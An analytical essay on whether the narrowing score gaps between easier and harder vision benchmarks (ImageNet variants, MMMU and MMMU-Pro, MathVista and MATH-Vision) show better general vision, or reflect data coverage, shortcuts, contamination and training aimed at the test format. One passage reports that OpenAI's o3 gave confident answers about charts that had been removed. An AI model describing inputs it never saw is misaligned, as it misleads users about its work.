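The main experiment is good evidence that CLIP doesn't rely on memorised test images, but it doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having learned from any. The team deleted only pictures that were more similar to a test image than ImageNet's closest match was. Other drawings and paintings could stay, including drawings of the same kinds of object, and a model can learn from these how people represent objects with lines. Removing every drawing and painting would directly test whether CLIP needs them to recognise sketches. The result also depends on how well a CLIP model measures similarity,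 since a picture wrongly scored as dissimilar stays in the training data.

### General ability or wider coverage

Everyone in this debate accepts that the web data matters, but they disagree about whether CLIP learned from it to handle unfamiliar kinds of images or just saw more kinds of images during training. The answer affects whether a smaller gap on ImageNet-Sketch is a reason to expect a smaller gap on a harder benchmark that nobody has built yet.

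Coverage may explain why CLIP does well on sketches and other renditions, since these are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. CLIP also does badly on some simple images that its training data seems not to have covered. OpenAI reports that CLIP correctly reads only 88% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while people read 99.75%. Recognising a digit should be easier than recognising an object in a sketch, so a general ability to cope with new kinds of images should have given CLIP a higher score on MNIST.

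Those who think CLIP generalises better can answer that the deletions from LAION reduced accuracy only slightly. They can also point to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs. CLIP also leads the ResNet-101 on these, by 5.8 and 39.7 points, so sketches and cartoons in the training data can't fully explain its lead.

Ordinary photographs differ in ways that training data may or may not cover. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) used software that describes in words how two sets of images differ, and found that ImageNetV2 has more people and more pictures that look like social media posts than ImageNet. The paper also compared a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 of similar ImageNet accuracy. On digital watches, CLIP was right 88% of the time and the ResNet-50 52%, and the software associated CLIP's advantage with pictures of several watches displayed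 together. Web images probably include many such pictures, but confirming this would require checking the training data, and one class is weak evidence.

The choice of the easier set also affects which models look robust. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2023) that measured robustness using YFCC-15M as the reference set, in addition to ImageNet. No model, including CLIP, stood out when YFCC-15M was the reference. One likely reason is that models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on ImageNet's test photographs that they lose on every other set. CLIP doesn't have this advantage, so its accuracy drops less. Miller and colleagues saw something similar when they tested ImageNet-trained models on the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures.

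If that is right, CLIP is more accurate on most kinds of images, and ImageNet is an exception where the ResNet-101 matches it. But the evidence so far suggests that CLIP's advantage comes more from training data that covers more kinds of images. The advantage appears when the training images are more varied, shrinks when the model is adapted to ImageNet, and doesn't extend to handwritten digits. CLIP's 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch is still an improvement for anyone who needs a program to recognise sketches, but a small gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch is weak evidence that the same model would do well on a kind of image missing from its training data.

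## Harder versions of tests that ask questions about images

The multimodal models that followed CLIP answer written questions about images, which gives them new ways to be right without seeing well, because a question's wording or its list of options can give away the answer. The best-documented attempt to prevent this is MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU test. MMMU-ProDescribes changes to existing questions in separate steps and reports scores after each, so readers can see which changes lowered the scores.

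### From MMMU to MMMU-Pro

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collects about 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects. Each has at least one picture, such as a chart, a map or a chemical structure, and usually four answer options.

A year later, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *MMMU-Pro* that language models could answer some of the questions without seeing the pictures. One question shows a political cartoon and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, used the fact that the Grange was an American farmers' organisation to choose "Western farmers". Another question asks for the stages of a viral infection shown in a figure. The model replied that it couldn't see the image, then correctly picked the option that listed the stages in the textbook order.

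The team built the harder version as follows:

1. They gave four text-only models the questions without the pictures, ten times each. If at least three of the models got a question right more than five times, they removed it. From the rest they drew 1,800 questions, 60 per subject.
2. They increased the options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them and people reviewed them twice. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear link to their picture, which left 1,730.
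3. They displayed each question on a simulated screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a photograph or screenshot. In this version the model gets only that picture and no typed text.

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the typed ten-option version and the photographed version.

### What each change does to the score

GPT-4o was the best model on MMMU in the 2024 comparison. The last column shows its scores corrected for chance, based on the random-guessing scores that Yue and colleagues report.

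| Version | GPT-4o | Random guessing | GPT-4o, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 69.1% | 22.1% | 60.3% |
| Filtered, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% | 53.0% |
| Filtered, ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% | 47.2% |
| Filtered, ten options, photographed | 49.7% | 12.4% | 42.6% |

After correcting for chance, the filter lowers GPT-4o's score by about 7 points, the extra options by 6 and the photographs by 5. In raw scores, the extra options cause the largest drop, at 10.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the filter and 4.3 for the photographs. About half of that 10.7-point drop occurs because random guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options.

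Some of the remaining effect of adding options probably comes from a subtler kind of guessing that the correction doesn't account for. Yue and colleagues read through answers that were right with four options and wrong with ten, and found that models often picked the closest option without having worked out the answer. That strategy fails more often when the list includes more wrong options that are close to the right one.

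The photographs affect weak and strong models differently. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% on the typed questions to 14.1% on the photographed ones, barely above guessing. Models that score this low may be unable to read the question. To check, the team asked models to copy out the text in the photographs and measured accuracy as 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the copy into the original and n is the length of the longer text. LLaVA-NeXT-13B copied the text with 51.1% accuracy and scored 14.5% on the photographed questions. GPT-4o copied the text with 92.3% accuracy, and telling it to do so before answering raised its score by only 0.3 points.

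But reading the text accurately isn't enough to answer the questions. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B copied text about equally well (87.8% and 88.1%), but they scored 24.0% and 38.0% on the questions. GPT-4o also wrote shorter answers to photographed questions and used a larger share of each answer to describe the picture. Of the 60 mistakes examined, 46% were reasoning errors, compared with 26% in the earlier study of MMMU. So the harder version seems to test reasoning at least as much as sight, and a model could close part of the gap by reasoning better about what it already sees.

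### Scores on both versions, 2024 to 2026

Developers have published the fullest results for newer models on both MMMU and MMMU-Pro. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of a multimodal model, compares that model with five others. Qwen, the company's model team, published a similar table for smaller versions. The chance-corrected gap assumes that random guessing scores 22.1% on MMMU and 12.6% on MMMU-Pro, the average for its two versions.

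| Model | Published by | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Raw gap | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yue and colleagues | 59.4% | 37.6% | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | Yue and colleagues | 65.8% | 46.9% | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yue and colleagues | 68.3% | 51.5% | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | Yue and colleagues | 69.1% | 51.9% | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen (developer) | 79.0% | 67.3% | 11.7 | 10.5 |
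| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen (developer) | 79.6% | 68.4% | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 80.6% | 69.3% | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 80.7% | 70.6% | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 84.3% | 78.5% | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 85.0% | 79.0% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 86.7% | 79.5% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
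| Gemini 3 Pro | Alibaba Cloud (developer) | 87.2% | 81.0% | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The gap narrowed from about 17 points for GPT-4o to about 6 for Gemini 3 Pro, or from 15 to 5 after correcting for chance. The ceiling at 100% explains only part of the narrowing. On the probit scale, the chance-corrected gap still fell from 0.39 to 0.20, whereas the probit gap on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

The scores in these rows were obtained under only roughly the same conditions. Yue and colleagues cite OpenAI for GPT-4o's MMMU score. Alibaba Cloud lists 79.5% for GPT-5.2, the same figure as in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, so Alibaba Cloud may have copied it instead of running the test. Scoring methods can differ even within one lab. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes using one method for MMMU and another for MMMU-Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) specifies that its MMMU-Pro score averages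 the typed and photographed versions, but a developer who reported only the typed version would show a smaller gap. These inconsistencies are unlikely to account for a fall of 11 points, but differences of a point or two between models mean little.

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) reports independent tests on the filtered questions with four options. For five of the models above (GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro), the scores are within about 0.3 points of their MMMU scores in the table. Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 2 points higher on the filtered questions, while GPT-5 scores 81.5%, below the 84.2% that OpenAI reports on MMMU. In 2024 the filter alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points. The filter seems to have almost no effect on most of these newer models, so the remaining gap probably comes mainly from the ten options and the photographs.

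The newest models have no row in the table because the independent leaderboards list MMMU-Pro scores without matching MMMU scores. Vals AI recorded its best result, 90.6%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and then retired the test as saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* with 89%. Both scores are above the estimates for the best human experts, 88.6% with four answer options and 85.4% with ten. But nobody gave the new version to people. Yue and colleagues derived these estimates from experts' answers to the original questions and assumed that photographing a question makes no difference to a person.

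Independent scores can also be wrong. The Vals AI leaderboard lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, below random guessing, while Alibaba Cloud reports 79.0% for Qwen3.5 on the harder format. The low score is more likely to come from cut-off answers or a marking program that misread the output than from the model's inability to interpret images.

### MathVista and MATH-Vision

MathVista and MATH-Vision both use mathematical problems with pictures, and models tend to do worse on MATH-Vision. Unlike MMMU-Pro, MATH-Vision isn't an edited version of the easier test. These results also come from Alibaba Cloud and Qwen.

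| Model | MathVista | MATH-Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 71.1% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 74.3% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.8% | 74.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.1% | 84.2% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.9% | 86.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.3% | 88.6% | 1.7 |

Within the Qwen family, the gap between MathVista and MATH-Vision scores shrank from 11.2 points to 1.7. The pattern is less clear across companies, where MathVista scores predict MATH-Vision scores poorly. GPT-5.2 has the smallest gap because it does rather badly on MathVista. Kimi K2.5 beats it by 7 points on MathVista but by only 1.2 on MATH-Vision.

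The tests are small enough to add some noise to the scores. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), the usual short version of MathVista has 1,000 questions and that of MATH-Vision has 304. Sampling error is about 2 points either way on MathVista, and would be about 4 on MATH-Vision if the testers used its short version. Alibaba Cloud also tested the other companies' models twice on MATH-Vision, with different answer formats, and reported the higher score, which should make those models' gaps look slightly smaller.

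### Answering without looking

The obvious test for text shortcuts is to remove the images and run the benchmark again. A model that still scores well above chance is using clues in the text. The filter in MMMU-Pro is a version of this test, and GPT-4o's 4.4-point loss (about 7 after correcting for chance) is the best available estimate of how much the shortcuts raised scores in 2024. The estimate is probably too high. Questions that a model can answer without the images are often easy, so removing them would lower scores even for a model that used the images on every question.

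The filter also goes out of date. It removed questions that Llama-3-70B and three other models of that period could answer without the picture. Newer language models know more, so they may be able to answer some of the 1,730 questions that survived in 2024 without it too. That would narrow the gap without any improvement in vision, and it may be why the filter no longer seems to lower recent models' scores, though better vision would have the same effect. Running the filter again with current text-only models would help separate the two explanations.

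OpenAI did a related experiment on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. With every image removed, its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The result doesn't include how many of those answers were right, but it shows that a fluent description of a chart doesn't prove the model used the chart.

### Leaked questions

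MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, some of which may well be in web training data. A model that had memorised questions would tend to do worse on them after someone reordered the options or changed the wording, and better on old, public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, tested twelve multimodal models on five benchmarks and found significant contamination, especially in companies' closed models and on older benchmarks. Some of it came from the underlying language model's earlier training on text alone. A developer who searches only the image training data for test items would miss this contamination.

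How many points contamination adds is less clear. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which even limited contamination raised scores significantly, and larger models gained the most. It also cites Llama 2's developers, who found that more than 16% of the items in MMLU, a text-only exam, were contaminated.

That count gives a rough estimate of how much leaked questions could narrow the gap between MMMU and MMMU-Pro. If a share m of the questions leaked and a model memorised them all, its score would rise by m(1 − p), where p is the share of them it would otherwise have got right. If m is 16% and p is GPT-4o's score on each test, its MMMU score would rise by 4.9 points and its MMMU-Pro score by 7.7, shrinking the gap from 17.2 points to 14.4. In general, an equal leak on both tests shrinks the gap by the fraction m, so about 64% of the questions would have to leak to reduce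 GPT-4o's gap to the 6.2 points of Gemini 3 Pro.

A leak confined to MMMU-Pro would explain more of the narrowing, but only 7.7 of the 11 points by which the gap fell. That is about a quarter of the 29-point difference between the two models on MMMU-Pro. It is more natural to assume that both tests leaked equally, since MMMU-Pro reuses MMMU's questions and new answer options do little to stop a model from using an answer it remembers. The 16% comes from a different kind of test, so this only suggests that contamination would have to be very widespread to explain most of the narrowing.

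### Longer reasoning and added tools

A model's score can depend on whether it is asked to reason step by step. On the typed ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when it answered directly and 55.0% when asked to reason first. That 12.3-point gain is nearly as large as the model's 13.3-point drop from MMMU to this version. Yue and colleagues used whichever prompt gave the higher score, so the gaps in the table already include any gain from reasoning.

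The gains from reasoning depend heavily on the subject. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design. The weaker LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in engineering and lost 17.1 in art. Reasoning probably helps more with calculation, once the model has read the diagram, than with seeing, because better seeing should have improved scores on art questions too.

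Newer models gain less from additional reasoning, at least on this test. Vals AI tested nine models with their built-in "thinking" mode on and off, and the mode added between 1.3 and 9.4 points. It added 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for step-by-step work in both cases, so these gains reflect only the reasoning beyond what the prompt already produced.

The effect of tools is easier to isolate because a tester can switch them off. A code interpreter lets a model write small programs, for example to crop part of a picture and enlarge it. Using one raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 91.1% to 95.8% on V*, a test about small details in large pictures, and from 43.3% to 52.3% on BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles. Alibaba Cloud puts the higher scores in its table and the lower ones in notes underneath. On BabyVision, Qwen3.5-397B beats Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% only with the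 interpreter.

It is fair to let a system use tools in a test, and someone who wants it to read circuit diagrams should test it with the tools it will have. But comparing scores is misleading when only one system had tools, as could easily happen with ZeroBench. OpenAI avoids this problem on MMMU-Pro by comparing GPT-5.4's score without tools, 81.2%, with GPT-5.2's 79.5%.

### Training aimed at the task type

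Developers can also train for the kind of question on the harder test without using its items. Few training sets combine dense text, pictures and hard reasoning, so Yue and colleagues wrote a program that turns any file of questions and images into screenshots like the ones in their test, MMMU-Pro. They suggest using it to produce training data in bulk. A model trained on such screenshots could lose much less accuracy on the photographed version without getting better at, say, judging distances.

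The clearest measured case is GUI grounding, a task for software that operates computers. A model gets a screenshot and an instruction and has to mark the right place on the screen. ScreenSpot, the standard test, has 1,272 instructions for phone, web and desktop screens, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) uses high-resolution screens from professional software, including engineering and video-editing programs, where targets are small and the layout is crowded.

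*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained small models for this task by reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts. The models also learned to use several tools that narrow the search to part of the screen. With only 18,500 examples, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters gained 11.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, from a starting score of 26.8%. A model of the same size that already specialised in screens reached 52.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, presumably a far more capable model in most other respects, scores 45.7% in Alibaba Cloud's results. The experiment changed the training and the tools together, so the 11.9-point gain can't be credited to training alone.

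Targeted training typically improves a model on the task it was trained for but not on others. This is hard to check in large general models because companies publish so little about their training data, but Qwen3.5 allows a partial test. Alibaba Cloud attributes the model's improvement after pretraining mainly to scaling up reinforcement learning on almost every kind of task its researchers could think of, and claims to have aimed for difficulty and generality rather than particular scores. The table shows what share of the previous model's errors disappeared.

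| Test | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3.5-397B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting objects) | 93.7% | 97.2% | 56% |
| MATH-Vision | 74.6% | 88.6% | 55% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 66.1% | 80.8% | 43% |
| V*, without the code interpreter | 85.9% | 91.1% | 37% |
| MMMU-Pro | 69.3% | 79.0% | 32% |
| MMMU | 80.6% | 85.0% | 23% |
| RealWorldQA | 81.3% | 83.9% | 14% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 62.0% | 65.6% | 9% |
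| EmbSpatialBench (spatial relations) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 1% |

The large gains in counting and finding small details suggest that the training taught more than exam technique, but spatial relations did not improve, so vision did not get better across the board. The gains seem broad but uneven, and they are largest where a program can easily check the answer, which is also where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This pattern at most suggests that reinforcement learning caused the gains, because Qwen3.5 is also a larger model, it saw far more images and text in pretraining, and all the scores come from its developer.

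Something in how the Qwen3.5 models were made appears to help them more on MMMU-Pro, the harder test, than on MMMU. The 35-billion-parameter model scores 81.4% on MMMU and 75.1% on MMMU-Pro, a gap of 6.3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 has nearly the same MMMU score but a gap of 10.1 points. The other Qwen3.5 models have gaps between 6.0 and 7.3 points, so the small gap isn't just luck with one model.

Defenders of such training reasonably reply that anyone learns a task by practising it. A model that learns to find the right button by training on screenshots has still learned to find it. People do send chatbots photographs of questions, so a model that has learned to handle them is more useful, whatever the developers' motive for teaching it. On this view, critics who call the gain "specific to the benchmark" are objecting only that developers trained the model on what the test covers.

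The reply is right about the task but doesn't settle anything beyond it. Measuring how far the skill extends beyond the training examples requires a test on material the developers didn't prepare for. GUI-Spotlight passes a modest version of such a test. It improved on the specialised starting model in all six groups of software in ScreenSpot-Pro, and the method worked on two different starting models. Screens from programs released after training would be a harder check. For MMMU-Pro, a fair check would keep the subjects and change the format, perhaps by asking for a written answer instead of offering ten options. A model should keep most of its advantage if it has learned to understand diagrams, but lose it if it has only learned to handle ten-option screenshots. Until someone runs that kind of test, the fall from 17 points to 6 is good evidence that models have become better at college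 questions in this format, but much weaker evidence that they have become better at understanding images.

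## Whether a narrowing gap shows better general vision

If newer models see better in general, they should also improve on visual tasks that nobody used to choose or tune them. They should do better on images that people find hard as well as on clear photographs, and handle tasks that anyone with good eyesight finds easy. A narrowing gap between two benchmarks does not measure any of this, so other evidence is needed.

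### The order of models on ImageNot

Models kept almost the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet test sets. On the version limited to photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked, none of the 13 best models that Recht and colleagues tested moved more than one place in top-5 accuracy. But the rebuilt sets used ImageNet's classes and came mostly from the same website, and every model had trained on ImageNet. A design that suits ImageNet could keep its lead on the rebuilt sets without being better on other images.

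Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed these similarities. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet's contest version but deliberately different from it:

1. They listed the nouns in the captions of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images, and dropped every noun that belongs to an ImageNet class.
2. They dropped nouns with too few images and nouns likely to bring up unsafe ones.
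3. They used RoBERTa, a language model that has never seen an image, to find captions close to each noun's dictionary definition.
4. They kept 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and nobody checked the labels.

A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time, while the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version gave results barely better than guessing.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, on ImageNot from random starting values. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they limited in advance how many training settings they would try for each one, and they widened the search only if a design failed to learn at all. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The best, EfficientNet V2, was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When each design's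 accuracy is divided by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets fall close to a line with a slope of 1.01.

The gap grew from about 17 points to 25 over the same series of designs. AlexNet scores 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while EfficientNet V2 scores 85% and about 60%. On the probit scale, the gap rose from about 0.4 to 0.8. Wrong labels may explain much of this. If 30% of ImageNot's labels were wrong and the models never reproduced the errors, their accuracy on the correctly labeled images would be 57% and 86%, almost the same as their ImageNet scores. The real share of wrong labels is unknown, but the example shows that progress can carry over to a new dataset while the gap widens.

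ImageNot tests network designs by training each network from scratch on ImageNot's images and then testing it on images from the same dataset. The result therefore shows that better designs also learn better from other web images, but not that a network trained on one dataset can handle another. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet, an attempt to recreate ImageNet from LAION images. They trace the difference to how people chose the pictures. ImageNet's builders looked at the images themselves, which favours stereotypical examples of a class, whereas LAIONet's builders selected by caption.

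The order of models is also less stable away from ordinary photographs. *LOVM* (2023) tries to predict from a text description of a dataset how vision models will rank on it. As a baseline, it used each model's ImageNet rank, which gives the same order for every dataset and so missed the changes in rank between datasets. Recent general-purpose models are also often compared by their averages over many tasks, and adding weak models to popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the leaders, according to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

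### A common factor across benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which could mean that one underlying ability drives them all. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, make use of this pattern. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, show how to extract such a common factor, using language models:

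1. Put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column for each of m benchmarks.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks agrees on the order of the models. This gives a square table of correlations, C.
3. Find the set of weights v for which Cv = λv, with λ as large as possible. A model's general score is the sum of its standardised benchmark scores, each multiplied by its weight.
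4. Divide λ by m to get the share of the variation in ranks that the general score accounts for.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the result is simple:

share = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

Ren and colleagues used 14 benchmarks, for which the share would be 7% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 100% if they all ranked the models identically. They found a share of 72% among 24 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and 71% among 22 chat models. A typical correlation of about 0.70 between benchmarks would produce these figures.

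The same calculation can be applied to the vision scores that Alibaba Cloud and Qwen published for eight models on MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista and MATH-Vision. The common factor accounts for about 87% of the variation in ranks. But eight models is a very small sample, and the tests are alike. All four use exam-style problems with pictures, and MMMU-Pro reuses MMMU's questions. The factor could just as well be skill at exam problems as skill at seeing. Adding a test of spatial relations, for example, might lower its share considerably.

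Even if one factor explained almost all the variation in scores, that wouldn't prove that there is one ability. If reading charts and recognising animals were completely separate skills, but each new model trained on more charts and more animals than the last, both scores could rise in step and one factor would account for all the variation. Training on more charts alone would still improve only chart reading. Ren and colleagues found that the general score had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The factor may therefore mostly reflect how much computation developers used, which can improve many separate skills at once.

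Ren and colleagues warn that including several versions derived from one model can skew the result. They also found that scores on some safety benchmarks were unrelated to the general score or fell as it rose.

A better test is to change one thing about a model and see which scores change. When OpenAI trained a classifier on CLIP's features, accuracy rose on ImageNet but not, on average, on seven other datasets. Alibaba Cloud's newer model made fewer than half as many errors as its predecessor in counting objects, but almost as many about spatial relations. If a single ability determined both scores, both should have improved in each case, unless something specific to one test held its score back.

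### Six datasets from practical work

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each one further on each of six datasets that experts had assembled for a practical purpose. They searched widely for the best training settings.

Across all 19 models, those that did better on ImageNet usually did better on the practical tasks too, but much of that trend came from the weakest models. The table gives the slope among models above 70% on ImageNet, with each dataset's measure rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The last column is the slope times 13, which is the predicted change for a rise from 70% to 83% on ImageNet.

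| Dataset | Task | Slope | Gain for 13 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Classify proteins in microscope images of cells | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name wild animals | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify plant diseases | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
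| EuroSAT | Classify land in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The correlations among these models are also low, between 0.05 and 0.44. They are weaker evidence than the slopes, because studying a narrower range of models tends to lower any correlation but doesn't by itself make the fitted line less steep.

A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy. Most reasonably good models get about 99% on handwritten digits, so a model that does better on ImageNet has almost no room to improve on that task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt therefore looked for evidence that higher scores were possible, and several of their datasets came from public competitions with strong entries to compare against.

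The eye-damage task gives the clearest answer, because scores had room to improve and better ImageNet designs barely raised them. The score measures agreement with clinicians, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The winning competition entry, which combined several models and used 88,702 extra images from an earlier competition, scored 0.936. With larger input images, more distortion during training and extra data, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. More varied distortion of colour and shape could by itself add about 0.03, or 3 points on the table's scale, whereas 13 points of ImageNet progress corresponded to only about 0.1 points on that scale.

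The camera-trap photographs are a partial exception, because progress on ImageNet did help with them, perhaps because ImageNet includes many animals. A large CLIP model trained with additional distortion reached 83.4% and beat the 19 main models, so newer models can still improve results on some practical tasks.

These results seem to conflict with ImageNot, where every improvement carried over. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt suggest that the source of the images matters. An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, but all 12 contain images from the web, as does ImageNot. ImageNot is also much larger, with 1,000 classes and about a million images, while the practical datasets have between 2 and 28 classes and at most 46,372 training images. Testing the same designs on a version of ImageNot cut to five classes and a few thousand images would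 help separate the two explanations. If the newer designs lost their lead there, the size of the task would matter more than the source of the images.

Models in the practical study also trained on the new task before being tested, whereas models are tested on harder versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNetV2, without further training. A model can therefore follow the ImageNetV2 trend line closely and still be no more useful to a doctor or a farmer than an older model.

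### Where the trend lines fail

In Camelyon17, where models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, accuracy on familiar images can be a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The new hospital stained and photographed its slides differently, and models that did equally well on the familiar hospitals differed widely there. Miller and colleagues found that this spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet didn't make the two accuracies agree any better. Strongly distorting the training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

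Miller and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. A trend line fitted badly when the noise was independent for each pixel, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

They explain the difference with a simple theory. Treat each picture as a list of d numbers, and a classifier as a direction w of length 1 in a space with d dimensions. The pictures in two classes centre on the points μ and −μ, with noise of size σ in every direction. The classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is:

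z = (w · μ) / σ

The harder test set multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. It also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The new score is:

z′ = (α / γ) × z + β(w · Δ) / (γσ)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction Δ is almost at right angles to any given w, so w · Δ is close to zero. Classifiers with very different accuracies then lie near a line with slope α / γ.

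The linear relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the changed ones fails when the change affects some classifiers more than others. In real images, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and little in others. Noise that is equally strong in all directions does the most damage to classifiers that rely on the directions with little variation. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on clean images can therefore differ widely on noisy ones.

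In this theory, models follow a line because the change is unrelated to how they differ. None of them has learned anything about the change, so a close fit to the line is poor evidence that better models have learned to handle it.

Misleading associations in the training data can bend the line that relates accuracy on the easier and harder tests. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which most pictures belong to a majority group and a few to a minority. In one of their examples, most cats appear indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The usual test has the same mix as the training data, 90% majority and 10% minority, while the harder test has equal numbers of both.

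Accuracy on the minority followed a curve when they plotted it against accuracy on the majority, and the curve bent more when the misleading association was stronger. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Suppose one model gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, and another gets 96% and 50%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the mixes in the experiment:

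- The score on the usual test rises from 87% to 91.4%.
- The score on the harder test falls from 75% to 73%.
- The gap grows from 12 points to 18.4.

The second model may only have learned to rely more on the background, but someone who looked only at the usual test would think it had better vision.

### Images that take people longer to recognise

A model that gets nearly every clear photograph right may still fail on objects in bad light or partly out of view. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) examined how benchmarks handle such images by measuring how long people need to look at an image to recognise what it shows.

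The researchers took about 2,500 images each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 classes of household objects, and cropped them around the object. Each image appeared on a screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced it, to stop the viewer from processing the original further, and the viewer chose one of the 50 classes. Seven people saw each image at each of six durations, and nobody saw the same image twice. The researchers defined an image's difficulty as the shortest time at which most viewers chose the right class. After removing faulty images, they had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images.

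The two datasets were about equally hard for people, and both contain few hard images. Slightly less than 90% of a typical benchmark score comes from easy images. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 images, viewers were almost always right when they had 10 seconds, so even the hard images contain enough information for a correct answer.

Most models did much worse on the hard images, and the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was wider for those images. People did almost equally well on the two datasets. Mayo and colleagues then compared smaller and larger models from the same family. In most families, the larger models had a smaller gap on easy images but not on hard ones, and in some families the gap on hard images grew. CLIP models came closest to people because their gap shrank on both easy and hard images, although this progress seemed to weaken in the largest versions.

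A mostly easy test set can hide this pattern. Suppose 90% of the images are easy, and newer models cut the gap on those from 20 points to 5 while the gap on hard images stays at 40. The overall gap falls from 22 points to 8.5 entirely because of the easy images, and the hard images now account for nearly half of the remaining gap.

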